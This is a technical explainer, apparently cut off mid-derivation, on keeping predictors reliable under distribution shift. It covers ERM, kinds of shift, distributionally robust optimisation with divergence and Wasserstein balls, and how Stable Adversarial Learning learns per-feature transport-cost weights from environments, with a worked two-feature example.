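# Stable adversarial learning and other ways to keep predictors reliable under distribution shift

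## Why predictors fail when test data differ from training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a predictor's training data and that of the data it is used on. Most machine learning assumes there is no such difference, but in practice there often is. For example, a translation system trained mostly on news articles may have to translate social media comments, which are far less formal (*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2021). The problem also occurs in healthcare and self-driving cars. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) attribute it to causes such as measurement errors, changing surroundings, and groups of people barely represented in the training data. Stable Adversarial Learning (SAL), which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Stable Adversarial Learning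 under Distributional Shifts*, is one of several training methods that aim to keep predictors reliable under such shifts.

All of these methods modify ordinary training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n examples, each with inputs x and a target y, ERM chooses the predictor f with the smallest average loss on them:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimization chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training examples. With squared loss and linear predictors, this is least squares. As the number of examples grows, the average approaches the expected loss under the training distribution, and the best predictor for squared loss is the conditional mean E[Y|X] under that distribution. Because the objective depends only on the training distribution, the predictor uses any correlation that lowers the average loss, regardless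 of what produced it.

If most waterbirds in a training set of photographs appear over water and most landbirds appear among trees, the background predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does, and ERM will use both. The classifier may then label a duck on a forest path as a landbird. Researchers built a well-known test set, Waterbirds, around this case. The link between background and species is a spurious correlation, which means that it holds in training but can vanish or reverse in use.

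### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and target Y factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the usual kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, more of the bird photographs may be taken at dusk, but the same picture should still get the same label. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, as when ducks make up a larger share of the birds in winter but look the same as before. Under Y|X shift, which many papers call concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting who receives food stamps from household attributes. American states have different eligibility rules, so two identical households in different states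 can have different outcomes.

These idealised cases overlap. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever and 20% of people without flu do. If one person in ten has flu, the probability that someone with a fever has flu is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. If half the population has flu, that probability rises to 80%. This is a label shift because only the frequency of flu has changed, but P(Y|X), the probability of flu given fever, changes as a result.

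*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definition of a Y|X shift fails where training and test inputs do not overlap. If no training photograph resembles a given test photograph, there is no training value of P(Y|X) to compare with the test value.

Reddy and colleagues explain why different kinds of distribution shift often occur together. Let U be a hidden variable whose distribution differs from place to place. If U influences only the target, which in turn influences the inputs, the result is label shift. If U influences only the inputs, which in turn determine the target, the result is covariate shift. If U influences both, it is a confounder, and every factor of the joint distribution can change at once.

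The most common kind of shift depends on the data. In image collections, most shifts are in P(X) because people tend to label the same picture the same way, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). Y|X shifts are common in tables of records about people, which lack many relevant variables. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that Y|X shifts were the most prevalent.

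### Environments, stable features and unstable features

An environment is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a year or a region. Environments matter because a single pooled dataset gives little indication of which correlations will last. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with pictures of cows. In one country 80% of the cows might stand in green pastures, and in another 90%. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength is a sign that it may not last. The paper adds that researchers routinely lose this information by shuffling their data. For example, the original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that its training and test sets would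 resemble each other.

A stable feature (S) is an input whose relation to the target is the same in every environment, while an unstable feature (V) is one whose relation changes between environments. In the photographs, the bird is stable and the background is unstable.

Stable and unstable features can be much harder to tell apart outside of images. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) retell a hospital case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model fitted to hospital patients predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for those with asthma, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and the association is dangerously wrong for people who have not yet been admitted. Asthma is an unstable feature here only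 because the data did not record intensive care. If the inputs had included that variable, the relation would have held under any admission policy. A feature's stability depends on what else the dataset contains, as well as on the feature itself.

### A worked example

A model with two inputs shows the failure exactly. Let S, ε and η be independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

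Y = S + ε
V = kY + η

The relation of Y to S never changes. Y affects V, and the number k, which sets the strength and direction of that effect, differs between environments. In training, k = 1. Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar example, but vary the noise levels instead of k.

With k = 1, V equals S + ε + η, and a linear predictor aS + bV misses the target by

Y − aS − bV = (1 − a − b)S + (1 − b)ε − bη

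The three variables are independent and have variance 1, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b²

Setting a = 1 − b removes the first term, and the sum of the other two is smallest at b = 1/2. Least squares therefore predicts (S + V)/2, with error 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. A predictor that uses S alone misses by ε and has error 1. Using V halves the error on the training distribution, so ERM uses it.

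Now keep the predictor (S + V)/2 and let k vary:

Y − (S + V)/2 = [(1 − k)S + (2 − k)ε − η]/2

error = [(1 − k)² + (2 − k)² + 1]/4

At k = −1 this error is (4 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.5, seven times the training error. Ignoring both inputs and always guessing zero would give a lower error of 2, because Y has mean 0 and variance 2. The predictor S misses by ε for every k, so its error is still 1.

| k | Error of (S + V)/2 | Error of S | Lowest possible error |
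|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column gives the error of the best predictor when k is known, which is (S + kV)/(1 + k²), with error 1/(1 + k²). At k = −1 this predictor is (S − V)/2. V is as informative as it was in training, but with the opposite sign, and all of the trained predictor's extra error comes from using the old sign. Since E[Y|S, V] has changed, this is a Y|X shift. P(X) shifts too, because the correlation between S and V also reverses.

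More data from the same environment would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. Adding a little data from another environment helps only partly. If 90% of the training examples come from k = 1 and 10% from k = −1, least squares on the pooled data gives S a weight of about 0.73 and V a weight of about 0.34. The error at k = −1 falls from 3.5 to about 2.3, still far above 1.

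But the stable predictor is not always the better choice. The error of (S + V)/2 stays below 1 for every k between about 0.38 and 2.62, so it is better to keep V if you expect only mild shifts. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, treating the four seasons as environments and training on one season at a time. Within the training season, a model with all four weather inputs had a median squared error of 37, compared with 41 for a model that used only humidity and wind speed, the inputs a selection method had identified as stable. In the other seasons the full model was still better on average, at 51 compared with 58, but its errors there had a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model. The selection method had used held-out data from all four seasons, which is more than one would usually have.

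### The invariance assumption

To separate stable from unstable features, a method has to assume something about how environments can differ. SAL assumes that the inputs split into S and V in such a way that, in every environment,

E[Y|S, V] = E[Y|S]

with the same function of S on the right-hand side each time. In words, the average target for a given S is the same everywhere, and V adds nothing to the prediction once S is known.

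This condition is strong because it implies that E[Y|X] is identical in all environments, which rules out any Y|X shift that moves the average target. P(X) can still change, including how S and V occur together. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) assume pure covariate shift, with test inputs that cover the same values as the training inputs. They prove that a subset S of the inputs suffices for the best prediction on the test data exactly when E[Y|S] = E[Y|X] in training. The condition is plausible for photographs labelled by people, since the label depends on the bird, but for tabular data it excludes much of the shift that Liu, Wang and colleagues found to be most common.

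It also excludes the worked example, where V is an effect of Y and helps to predict Y even when S is known. At k = 1, E[Y|S, V] is (S + V)/2, while E[Y|S] is S. One of the experiments in the SAL paper generates V from Y in the same way and breaks the assumption too. The worked example does satisfy a weaker condition, that E[Y|S] is the same function in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues need only this weaker condition, and they apply it both to the inputs and to features that a model computes from them.

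Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the stable features "fully informative" if the other inputs add no further information about the target, and "partially informative" if they do. In linear regression, ERM fails in the partial case, as the worked example shows. In the full case, where the strong assumption holds, ERM succeeds if the model has the right form, because with enough data least squares gives V a weight of zero.

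The problem returns when the model is too simple or there is too little data. Suppose Y depends on S², the model is linear, and V happens to correlate with S² in the training data. Least squares will then use V as a substitute for the missing S² term, even though V gives no additional information about Y once S is known.

Classification can fail even without such a mismatch. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals a stable input that is 0 or 1. An unstable input, also 0 or 1 in training, usually agrees with it. One rule adds the stable input to half the unstable one and predicts 1 if the sum exceeds 0.75. This rule classifies every possible training point correctly, so training error is no basis for preferring the rule that ignores the unstable input. But if the unstable input later takes the value −1 while the stable one is 1, the sum is 0.5 and the rule wrongly predicts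 0.

There may also be no useful stable set. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays whose style (text on the image, orientation, colouring) depends on the hospital department, which nobody recorded. In their causal model, any prediction that conditions on the X-ray or its style is unstable, and the only stable choice among the ordinary conditional distributions is the overall frequency of pneumonia. Reddy and colleagues argue that under hidden confounding a good predictor has to learn relations specific to each environment. They cite Nastl and Hardt's study of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used all the inputs did better than models that used only the causal ones, both on shifted data and on data like the training set.

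Researchers have responded to the failure of ERM in several ways. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the framework SAL builds on, chooses the predictor that does best under the least favourable distribution near the training data. Other methods, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), look for relations that persist across environments. Stable learning methods reweight the training examples until the features no longer depend on one another, so that the predictor can no longer use V as a proxy for S. When the data come with known groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, one can train the predictor to minimise the loss on the group where it is highest.

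## Training against the worst distribution near the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set U of distributions around the training distribution P:

minimise over f: max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)]

U is the uncertainty set, which many papers call the ambiguity set. It usually contains every distribution within some radius ρ of P. In practice P is the training sample, with weight 1/n on each example. If the test distribution lies in U, the average test loss cannot exceed the worst-case value that training minimised, apart from sampling error. The drawback is that the predictor is also trained against every other distribution in U, including those that never occur in use. The size of this drawback depends on which distributions count as near. Most work on DRO measures nearness either with divergences, which compare the probabilities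 that P and Q give to the same point, or with Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move to turn P into Q.

### Reweighting the training examples

An f-divergence depends on the ratio q/p of the two probabilities at each point:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[h(q/p)]

Here h is a convex function with h(1) = 0. (It is the f of the name, written h because f already stands for the predictor.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence has h(t) = t log t, and the χ² divergence has h(t) = (t − 1)²/2. On a sample, q/p is simply a weight wᵢ on each example, so the worst case solves

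maximise over w: (1/n) Σ wᵢ lossᵢ, subject to (1/n) Σ h(wᵢ) ≤ ρ

with weights that are non-negative and average 1. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 examples wrong, each error counts as a loss of 1, and the uncertainty set is a χ² ball with ρ = 0.5. The worst weights are 4 on every error and 2/3 on every correct example, and the error rate rises from 10% to 40%.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this worst case depends on the upper tail of the losses under the training distribution itself. For the χ² ball it equals

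min over η: √(1 + 2ρ) · √E_P[max(loss − η, 0)²] + η

Losses below the best η drop out of the average, and squaring gives the largest losses extra influence. Training against the worst reweighting is therefore the same as training on the examples with the highest losses. This suits datasets where the predictor does badly on a minority that nobody has labelled as a group, such as speakers with an uncommon accent.

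The worst case is harder to estimate when h grows more slowly than t², because the ball then contains more extreme reweightings. When h grows like t^1.5, for instance, the excess worst-case loss shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as much data instead of four. Duchi and Namkoong prove a matching lower bound, so no other estimator can do much better in general. They leave the choice of h and ρ as an open question, but suggest a heuristic of splitting the training data into validation sets that deliberately differ from one another, for example by outcome, and using the differences as a stand-in for future shifts. They also point out that the objective isn't guaranteed to beat ERM when the actual shift is milder than the worst one. In their experiments, losses on hard subpopulations were lower, but average performance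 fell moderately.

### When the worst reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

A more basic objection for classification is that DRO with an f-divergence ball can yield the classifier that is best for the training distribution, as Hu, Niu and colleagues prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016).

The χ² ball makes the reason easy to see. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the only harmful reweighting moves weight from correct examples to errors, and it makes no difference which errors receive it. The worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate e:

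worst-case error = e + √(2ρe(1 − e)), up to a maximum of 100%

With ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 40%, 20% becomes 60%, and 50% becomes 100%. Since the worst-case error rises with e, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergence balls in general, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. Choosing settings by their worst-case error rate therefore amounts to choosing them by their ordinary error rate.

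Classifiers are seldom trained on the error rate itself, which jumps as the parameters change, but on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss. The paper has two results for this case. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is fully known, some solution of the DRO problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. This requires a differentiable h and a loss from a family that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. The result is weaker with limited data and a limited model that outputs a single number. Any stationary point of DRO training is then also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly fitted examples. Under a mild further condition, which always holds for the Kullback–Leibler ball, the steeper version of a standard convex loss is still a legitimate classification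 loss. DRO training is therefore still a search for the best classifier for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers.

The argument relies on the training loss being different from the error rate that matters in use. In regression, the squared loss usually serves as both the training loss and the measure of error in use, so robustness in terms of that loss can be real, although outliers remain a problem. The proofs also require that each example can be reweighted separately, so they do not carry over to other kinds of uncertainty sets. *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the SAL paper, cites the result as if it covered DRO for classification as a whole, which is broader than what Hu and colleagues prove.

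Their remedy is to restrict the reweighting. The user divides the training data into groups, such as classes, subcategories, or times and places of collection, and all examples in a group share one weight. For a χ²-type divergence and a small radius δ, the worst-case error is then

ordinary error + √δ · (standard deviation of the error across groups)

and the second term no longer depends on the ordinary error alone. Hu and colleagues compared ERM, unrestricted DRO and the grouped version in twelve settings built from eight datasets. Unrestricted DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve. The grouped version had a lower worst-case error over groups than ERM in eleven. On the Adult dataset, for example, that figure fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The grouped method trained on the cross-entropy loss, so it did not minimise these error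 rates directly, but training and testing used the same groups and the same radius. The gains therefore indicate protection against the kind of shift that the user specified in advance. They are weaker evidence about shifts that the user failed to foresee. Later work on worst-group training develops the same idea.

### Moving the training examples

Reweighting also cannot create new data points, in regression or in classification. If a training set contains no waterbird photographed on land, no set of weights will produce one. Wasserstein balls remove this restriction because they also contain distributions with data points that are not in the training set.

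The definition starts from a transport cost c(z, z′), the price of moving one unit of probability from z to z′. A transport plan M specifies how much probability goes from each point to each other point in order to turn P into Q. Formally, it is a joint distribution of (Z, Z′) in which Z has distribution P and Z′ has distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance is the expected cost of the cheapest plan:

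W(P, Q) = min over M of E_M[c(Z, Z′)]

For prediction, a common choice is the squared distance between inputs, with an infinite cost for changing the label:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖² if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

Every distribution in the ball then has the same P(Y) as the training data, but P(Y|X) can change because the inputs move while their labels stay fixed.

In the worked example, Y = S + ε and V = kY + η. Changing k from its training value of 1 leaves S unchanged and moves V by (k − 1)Y. No transport plan gives a smaller mean squared displacement, so this distance is (1 − k)²E[Y²] = 2(1 − k)². It is 2 at k = 0, where V carries no information about Y, and 8 at k = −1, where the correlation has reversed.

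Maximising over all distributions in such a ball looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many and each can put probability anywhere. A duality theorem reduces it to a manageable problem:

max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[φ_λ(Z)] }

φ_λ(z) = max over z′ of { loss(z′) − λc(z′, z) }

The radius ρ limits how far the data points can move in total, so moving one point further leaves less movement for the others. The multiplier λ replaces this limit with a penalty on movement. For a fixed λ, we can treat each point separately and find the nearby position where the loss minus the penalty for moving there is highest. Minimising over λ then finds the penalty at which the points' combined movement reaches the limit. A large λ corresponds to a small radius.

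### Training with a fixed price

Even with duality, finding the right λ for a given ρ is too expensive when the model is a neural network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this step by choosing λ in advance and leaving it fixed. Their procedure, written here for the cost above and a model with parameters θ, repeats three steps:

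1. Draw a training example (x, y) and set x̃ = x.
2. Move x̃ uphill on loss(θ; x̃, y) − λ‖x̃ − x‖², by repeating x̃ ← x̃ + s[∇ₓloss(θ; x̃, y) − 2λ(x̃ − x)] with a small step size s. In their experiments they repeat this 15 times.
3. Update θ ← θ − α∇_θ loss(θ; x̃, y), with x̃ held constant.

Holding x̃ constant in the last step is valid because x̃ is at a maximum, where moving it slightly has no first-order effect on the value. Training takes five to ten times as long as ERM.

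The ascent in step 2 reliably finds the maximum only if λ is large enough. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change as x changes. The loss can curve upward by at most L, and the penalty curves downward by 2λ, so their sum has a single peak if λ > L/2. This argument requires the loss to be smooth in x, so it doesn't apply to networks built from ReLU units, a common type with a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for those networks is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth units instead.

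Since λ is now fixed, the user no longer chooses the radius. Training determines it instead, as the average cost of the perturbations,

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

A guarantee survives for every other radius as well. For bounded losses, with high probability and for all ρ at once,

worst-case loss at radius ρ ≤ λρ + (1/n) Σ φ_λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + εₙ

where εₙ is a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. The bound covers the distribution behind the data as well as the sample, and apart from εₙ it is tight at ρ = ρ̂. Sinha and colleagues concede that εₙ may be too large for the bound to be of practical use where security is critical. The other terms are only as good as the search in step 2. If λ is too small, the ascent may stop at a lower peak and underestimate φ_λ, and the computed figure may then be below the true worst case. Sinha and colleagues accordingly describe their method as a heuristic when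 λ is small.

According to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), that exception covers most neural networks in practice. L is hard to bound even approximately. Even for the simpler problem of how fast a network's output can change, known bounds for standard architectures such as AlexNet can reach the order of a million. A λ large enough to satisfy the condition keeps the perturbed points so close to the originals that the procedure becomes almost the same as ERM. Useful values of λ are much smaller, and at those values the objective being maximized around each point has many peaks.

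In that setting, separate searches also incur unnecessary transport cost. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with two points that start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and climb to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. If the two points exchanged destinations, the perturbed data would be the same, but the total would fall to 28.0. In an optimal solution, no such exchange can lower the total, and the paper bases two new solvers on this fact. One pools the perturbed points in a batch, assigns each original point to the perturbed point that suits it best, and continues the ascent from there. For any λ > 0, the probability that this solver comes close to the true worst case approaches 1 as the batch grows, provided that the data come from a distribution with positive density everywhere. The other solver trains a second network to produce the perturbations,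 using an architecture that prevents such wasteful pairings. On CIFAR-10 images, the second solver raised accuracy under a strong suite of attacks to 57.7%, compared with 48.9% for separate ascent.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add random noise to each ascent step. This method produces a range of harmful perturbations around each training point instead of a single one, and solves a version of the problem whose distance includes an entropy term. Without the noise, the update is the same as in step 2. One variant discards unpromising copies of a point and duplicates promising ones, which helps the search leave a poor local maximum.

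These solvers come closer to the worst case for a given transport cost, but they do not show whether that worst case resembles any shift the predictor will encounter. Linear regression is useful for examining this question because its worst case has an exact formula.

### The worst case in linear regression

Take a linear predictor with coefficient vector b, squared loss, and the cost above. Let r be the residual y − b·x at some data point. Moving x by a distance t changes the residual by at most ‖b‖t, and the most harmful direction is along b, with the sign that makes the residual larger. The search around the point becomes

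φ_λ = max over t ≥ 0 of { (|r| + ‖b‖t)² − λt² }

If λ > ‖b‖², the maximum is at t = |r|‖b‖/(λ − ‖b‖²), so the points that already fit worst move furthest. The value there is r²λ/(λ − ‖b‖²). Averaging over the data replaces r² with the mean squared error (MSE), and minimising λρ + MSE · λ/(λ − ‖b‖²) over λ gives

worst-case loss = (√MSE + √ρ‖b‖)²

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) prove this in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. They also prove it for other ways of measuring distance, each of which leads to a different norm of b. For example, if distance is measured by the largest change in any single input, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the method is the square-root lasso, a standard technique in statistics. Minimising the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is thus the same as least squares with a penalty on large coefficients,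 which statisticians had already used for other reasons.

The formula also lets us check the guarantee for a fixed λ. For the ERM predictor of the worked example, (S + V)/2, both MSE and ‖b‖² are 1/2. With λ = 1, the achieved radius ρ̂ is 1 and the bound, without the sampling error, is ρ + 1. The bound equals the true worst case of 2 at ρ = 1, and at ρ = 4 it is 5, while the true worst case is 4.5.

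The right size for ρ depends on its purpose. Blanchet and colleagues want to protect the estimate against sampling error, so they choose the smallest radius at which the true coefficients are still plausible at a given confidence level. With this choice, √ρ shrinks roughly like 1/√n as the sample size n grows. This radius offers no lasting protection against a distribution shift, because the shift does not shrink as training data are added. Protecting against a shift requires a fixed radius large enough to contain it.

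### Over-pessimism

If the set has to be very large to contain the likely test distribution, training optimises for implausible worst cases and the predictor has little confidence in any answer. Liu and colleagues call this over-pessimism. A classifier may end up giving every class the same probability. Blanchet and colleagues show that, in logistic regression with unsquared distance as the cost, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus the penalty ρ‖b‖. When ρ is large enough, the best b is zero, and without an intercept the predicted probability is one half for every input.

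The worked example allows an exact calculation. With unlimited training data at k = 1, the task is to find the coefficients a on S and b on V that minimise

√[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b²] + √ρ · √(a² + b²)

When the coefficients are near zero, the first term falls fastest in the direction of the inputs' covariances with Y, which are 1 for S and 2 for V. At zero, it falls in that direction at a rate of √(1² + 2²)/√Var(Y) = √(5/2). The penalty rises at a rate of √ρ in every direction. So if ρ is 2.5 or more, moving away from zero raises the penalty at least as much as it lowers the first term. The predictor is then zero for every input, and its error is Var(Y) = 2 in every environment.

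| ρ | Weight on S | Weight on V | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = 0 | Error at k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.70 | 3.51 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 1.86 | 2.55 |
| 2.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S alone, for comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The environment with k = −1 is at distance 8 from the training distribution. Any ball that contains it is more than three times as large as the one at which both coefficients reach zero, so only a predictor that ignores its inputs gives full protection against the reversal. Smaller balls give little protection. At k = 0, every robust predictor in the table does worse than ERM. At k = −1, the error first rises slightly as the radius grows, to about 3.64 near ρ = 0.1, and then falls.

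The guarantee holds throughout. The ball of radius 2 just reaches k = 0, where the bound on the error is 1.95 and the actual error is 1.86. But using S alone would have given an error of 1.

DRO does not find the stable predictor because the ball contains many distributions in which the relation between S and Y also changes. By the formula, the worst-case error is (1 + √ρ)² for S alone and (1 + √ρ)²/2 for the ERM predictor, so the stable predictor is twice as bad by this criterion at every radius. In reality the relation between S and Y never changes, so the formula overstates the risk of relying on S.

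The penalty also wrongly shifts the balance between the two features toward V, the unstable one. ERM weights S and V equally. As ρ approaches 2.5 from below, the ratio of S's coefficient to V's approaches that of their covariances, 1 to 2, although both coefficients are close to zero by then.

This last effect depends on the units of measurement. V has a variance of 3 and S a variance of 1, so a move of a given length disturbs V less than S. If V is first rescaled to variance 1, the same calculation gives a final ratio of 1 to 2/3 in the original units, and reliance on V falls relative to S. Even then, the error at k = −1 stays above 2 until both coefficients reach zero. The transport cost determines which feature the training protects, but neither choice of units is based on which relation will last. SAL therefore uses differences between environments to learn a separate weight for each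 feature in the transport cost.

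## How Stable Adversarial Learning sets a separate budget for each feature

If wᵢ is the weight that SAL gives to feature i, moving the inputs from x to x′ without changing the label costs

c_w(x, x′) = ‖w ⊙ (x − x′)‖² = Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Changing the label still has an infinite cost. Moving a feature with weight 10 costs 100 times as much as moving a feature with weight 1 by the same distance, so the worst-case distribution mostly moves the cheaper one. A high weight protects a feature from perturbation.

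Liu and colleagues want very high weights on stable features and weights near 1 on unstable ones. Training perturbs the inputs while the label stays fixed, which makes sense only for some features. In a photograph labelled "waterbird", changing the bird from a duck to a sparrow makes the label wrong, but changing only the background leaves it correct.

SAL requires the smallest weight to be exactly 1. Without this condition, the weights and the radius ρ would both control the overall size of the budget. Doubling every weight would make each move use four times as much of the budget, which has the same effect as dividing ρ by four.

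For fixed weights, this is the same as multiplying each input by its weight and then using the ordinary unweighted ball. In linear regression, the coefficient on the rescaled input is bᵢ/wᵢ, so the worst case becomes

worst-case loss = (√MSE + √ρ · √(Σ bᵢ²/wᵢ²))²

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a more general version of this formula. They also learn the transport cost from data, but without environments. In the formula, a high weight on a feature reduces the penalty on its coefficient.

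### The worked example with S protected

Suppose that, in the worked example, S has unlimited weight and V has weight 1, with training again at k = 1. The penalty on S's coefficient a disappears, and for any coefficient b on V, the best choice is a = 1 − b. It remains to minimise

√[(1 − b)² + b²] + √ρ · |b|

As b rises from zero, the first term initially falls at a rate of 1 and the second rises at a rate of √ρ. The expression is convex, so its minimum is at b = 0 whenever ρ is at least 1. Training then returns the stable predictor S, whose error is 1 in every environment. When the radius ρ is below 1, the minimum is at b = ½[1 − √(ρ/(2 − ρ))].

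| ρ | Coefficient of S | Coefficient of V | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = 0 | Error at k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.5 and k = −1, the unweighted ball gave an error of 3.51, about the same as ERM, and the weighted ball gave half that.

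The reversal at k = −1 moves only V, so it is still at distance 8 and a ball of radius 8 contains it. The error of S is at most 1 throughout this ball, while the best guarantee with equal weights is 2.

With a finite weight on S, over-pessimism returns, but a large weight confines it to much larger radii. The predictor becomes zero when ρ reaches (w_S² + 4)/2, which is 2.5 for equal weights and 52 for w_S = 10. The predictor also still relies somewhat on V. With w_S = 10 and ρ = 1, it is about 0.81S + 0.14V, and its error at k = −1 is about 1.43.

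### Learning the weights from environments

These results assume that we already know which feature to protect. SAL has to find out from training data that come from several labelled environments. It solves two problems, each of which depends on the other. The first is DRO with the weighted cost, where P₀ is the pooled training distribution and θ stands for the model's parameters:

θ(w) = the θ that minimises: max over Q with W_w(Q, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_Q[loss(θ; X, Y)]

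The second chooses the weights by how well the resulting predictor does in the separate environments:

minimise over w: R(θ(w)) = average over e of L_e(θ(w)) + α · (largest L_e − smallest L_e)

L_e is the average loss in environment e. The first term of R rewards accuracy, the second penalises uneven performance, and α sets the balance between them. Because the average is over environments, a small environment counts as much as a large one, whereas in pooled training the larger one dominates.

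Solving the first problem afresh for every candidate w would be far too slow, so the algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Set every weight to 1, which gives the ordinary unweighted cost.
2. Copy the inputs X to X̃ and take m uphill steps, X̃ ← X̃ + s[∇ₓloss(θ; X̃, Y) − 2λ w² ⊙ (X̃ − X)], where w² contains the squared weights.
3. Take a gradient step on θ, using the perturbed inputs X̃ with their original labels. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
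4. Compute R for the current θ and take several gradient steps on w.
5. Replace w with the nearest allowed set of weights and go back to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 are the fixed-λ procedure of Sinha and colleagues with a different cost.

Fixing λ also lets us learn the weights in the worked example. If we instead fixed ρ = 8 and started with equal weights, the first predictor would be zero and would stay zero under small changes to w. The gradient for the weights would then be zero, so learning would never start. With λ fixed, the predictor shrinks as λ falls but never reaches zero, so some gradient remains.

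The uphill steps overshoot once sλwᵢ² exceeds roughly 1. With λ = 1 and s = 0.01, this happens at a weight of about 10, so very high weights require very small steps. Step 5 can also have more than one nearest set of allowed weights. With two features, for example, (3, 3) is equally close to (1, 3) and (3, 1), which protect different features.

### The gradient for the weights

Step 4 needs the derivative of R with respect to w, but w doesn't appear in R directly. The weights affect the perturbed inputs, the perturbed inputs affect the trained parameters, and the parameters affect the losses. The chain rule gives one factor for each link:

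∂R/∂w = ∂R/∂θ · ∂θ/∂X̃ · ∂X̃/∂w

The first factor is easy to compute. It is the average of the environments' loss gradients, plus α times the difference between the gradients of the environments with the highest and lowest losses.

The second factor measures how the parameters would change if the perturbed inputs were slightly different. Each training step subtracts ε_θ∇_θloss(θ; X̃, Y) from θ, where ε_θ is the step size. SAL differentiates this quantity with respect to X̃ and adds up the results over the steps:

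∂θ/∂X̃ ≈ −ε_θ Σₜ ∂[∇_θloss(θₜ; X̃, Y)]/∂X̃

This is an approximation because a change in X̃ also changes θ after the first step, and therefore all later gradients, but the sum leaves that effect out.

For the third factor, SAL treats the uphill steps on the inputs in the same way. Both versions of the paper print

∂X̃/∂w ≈ −2sλ Σₜ Diag(X̃ₜ − X)

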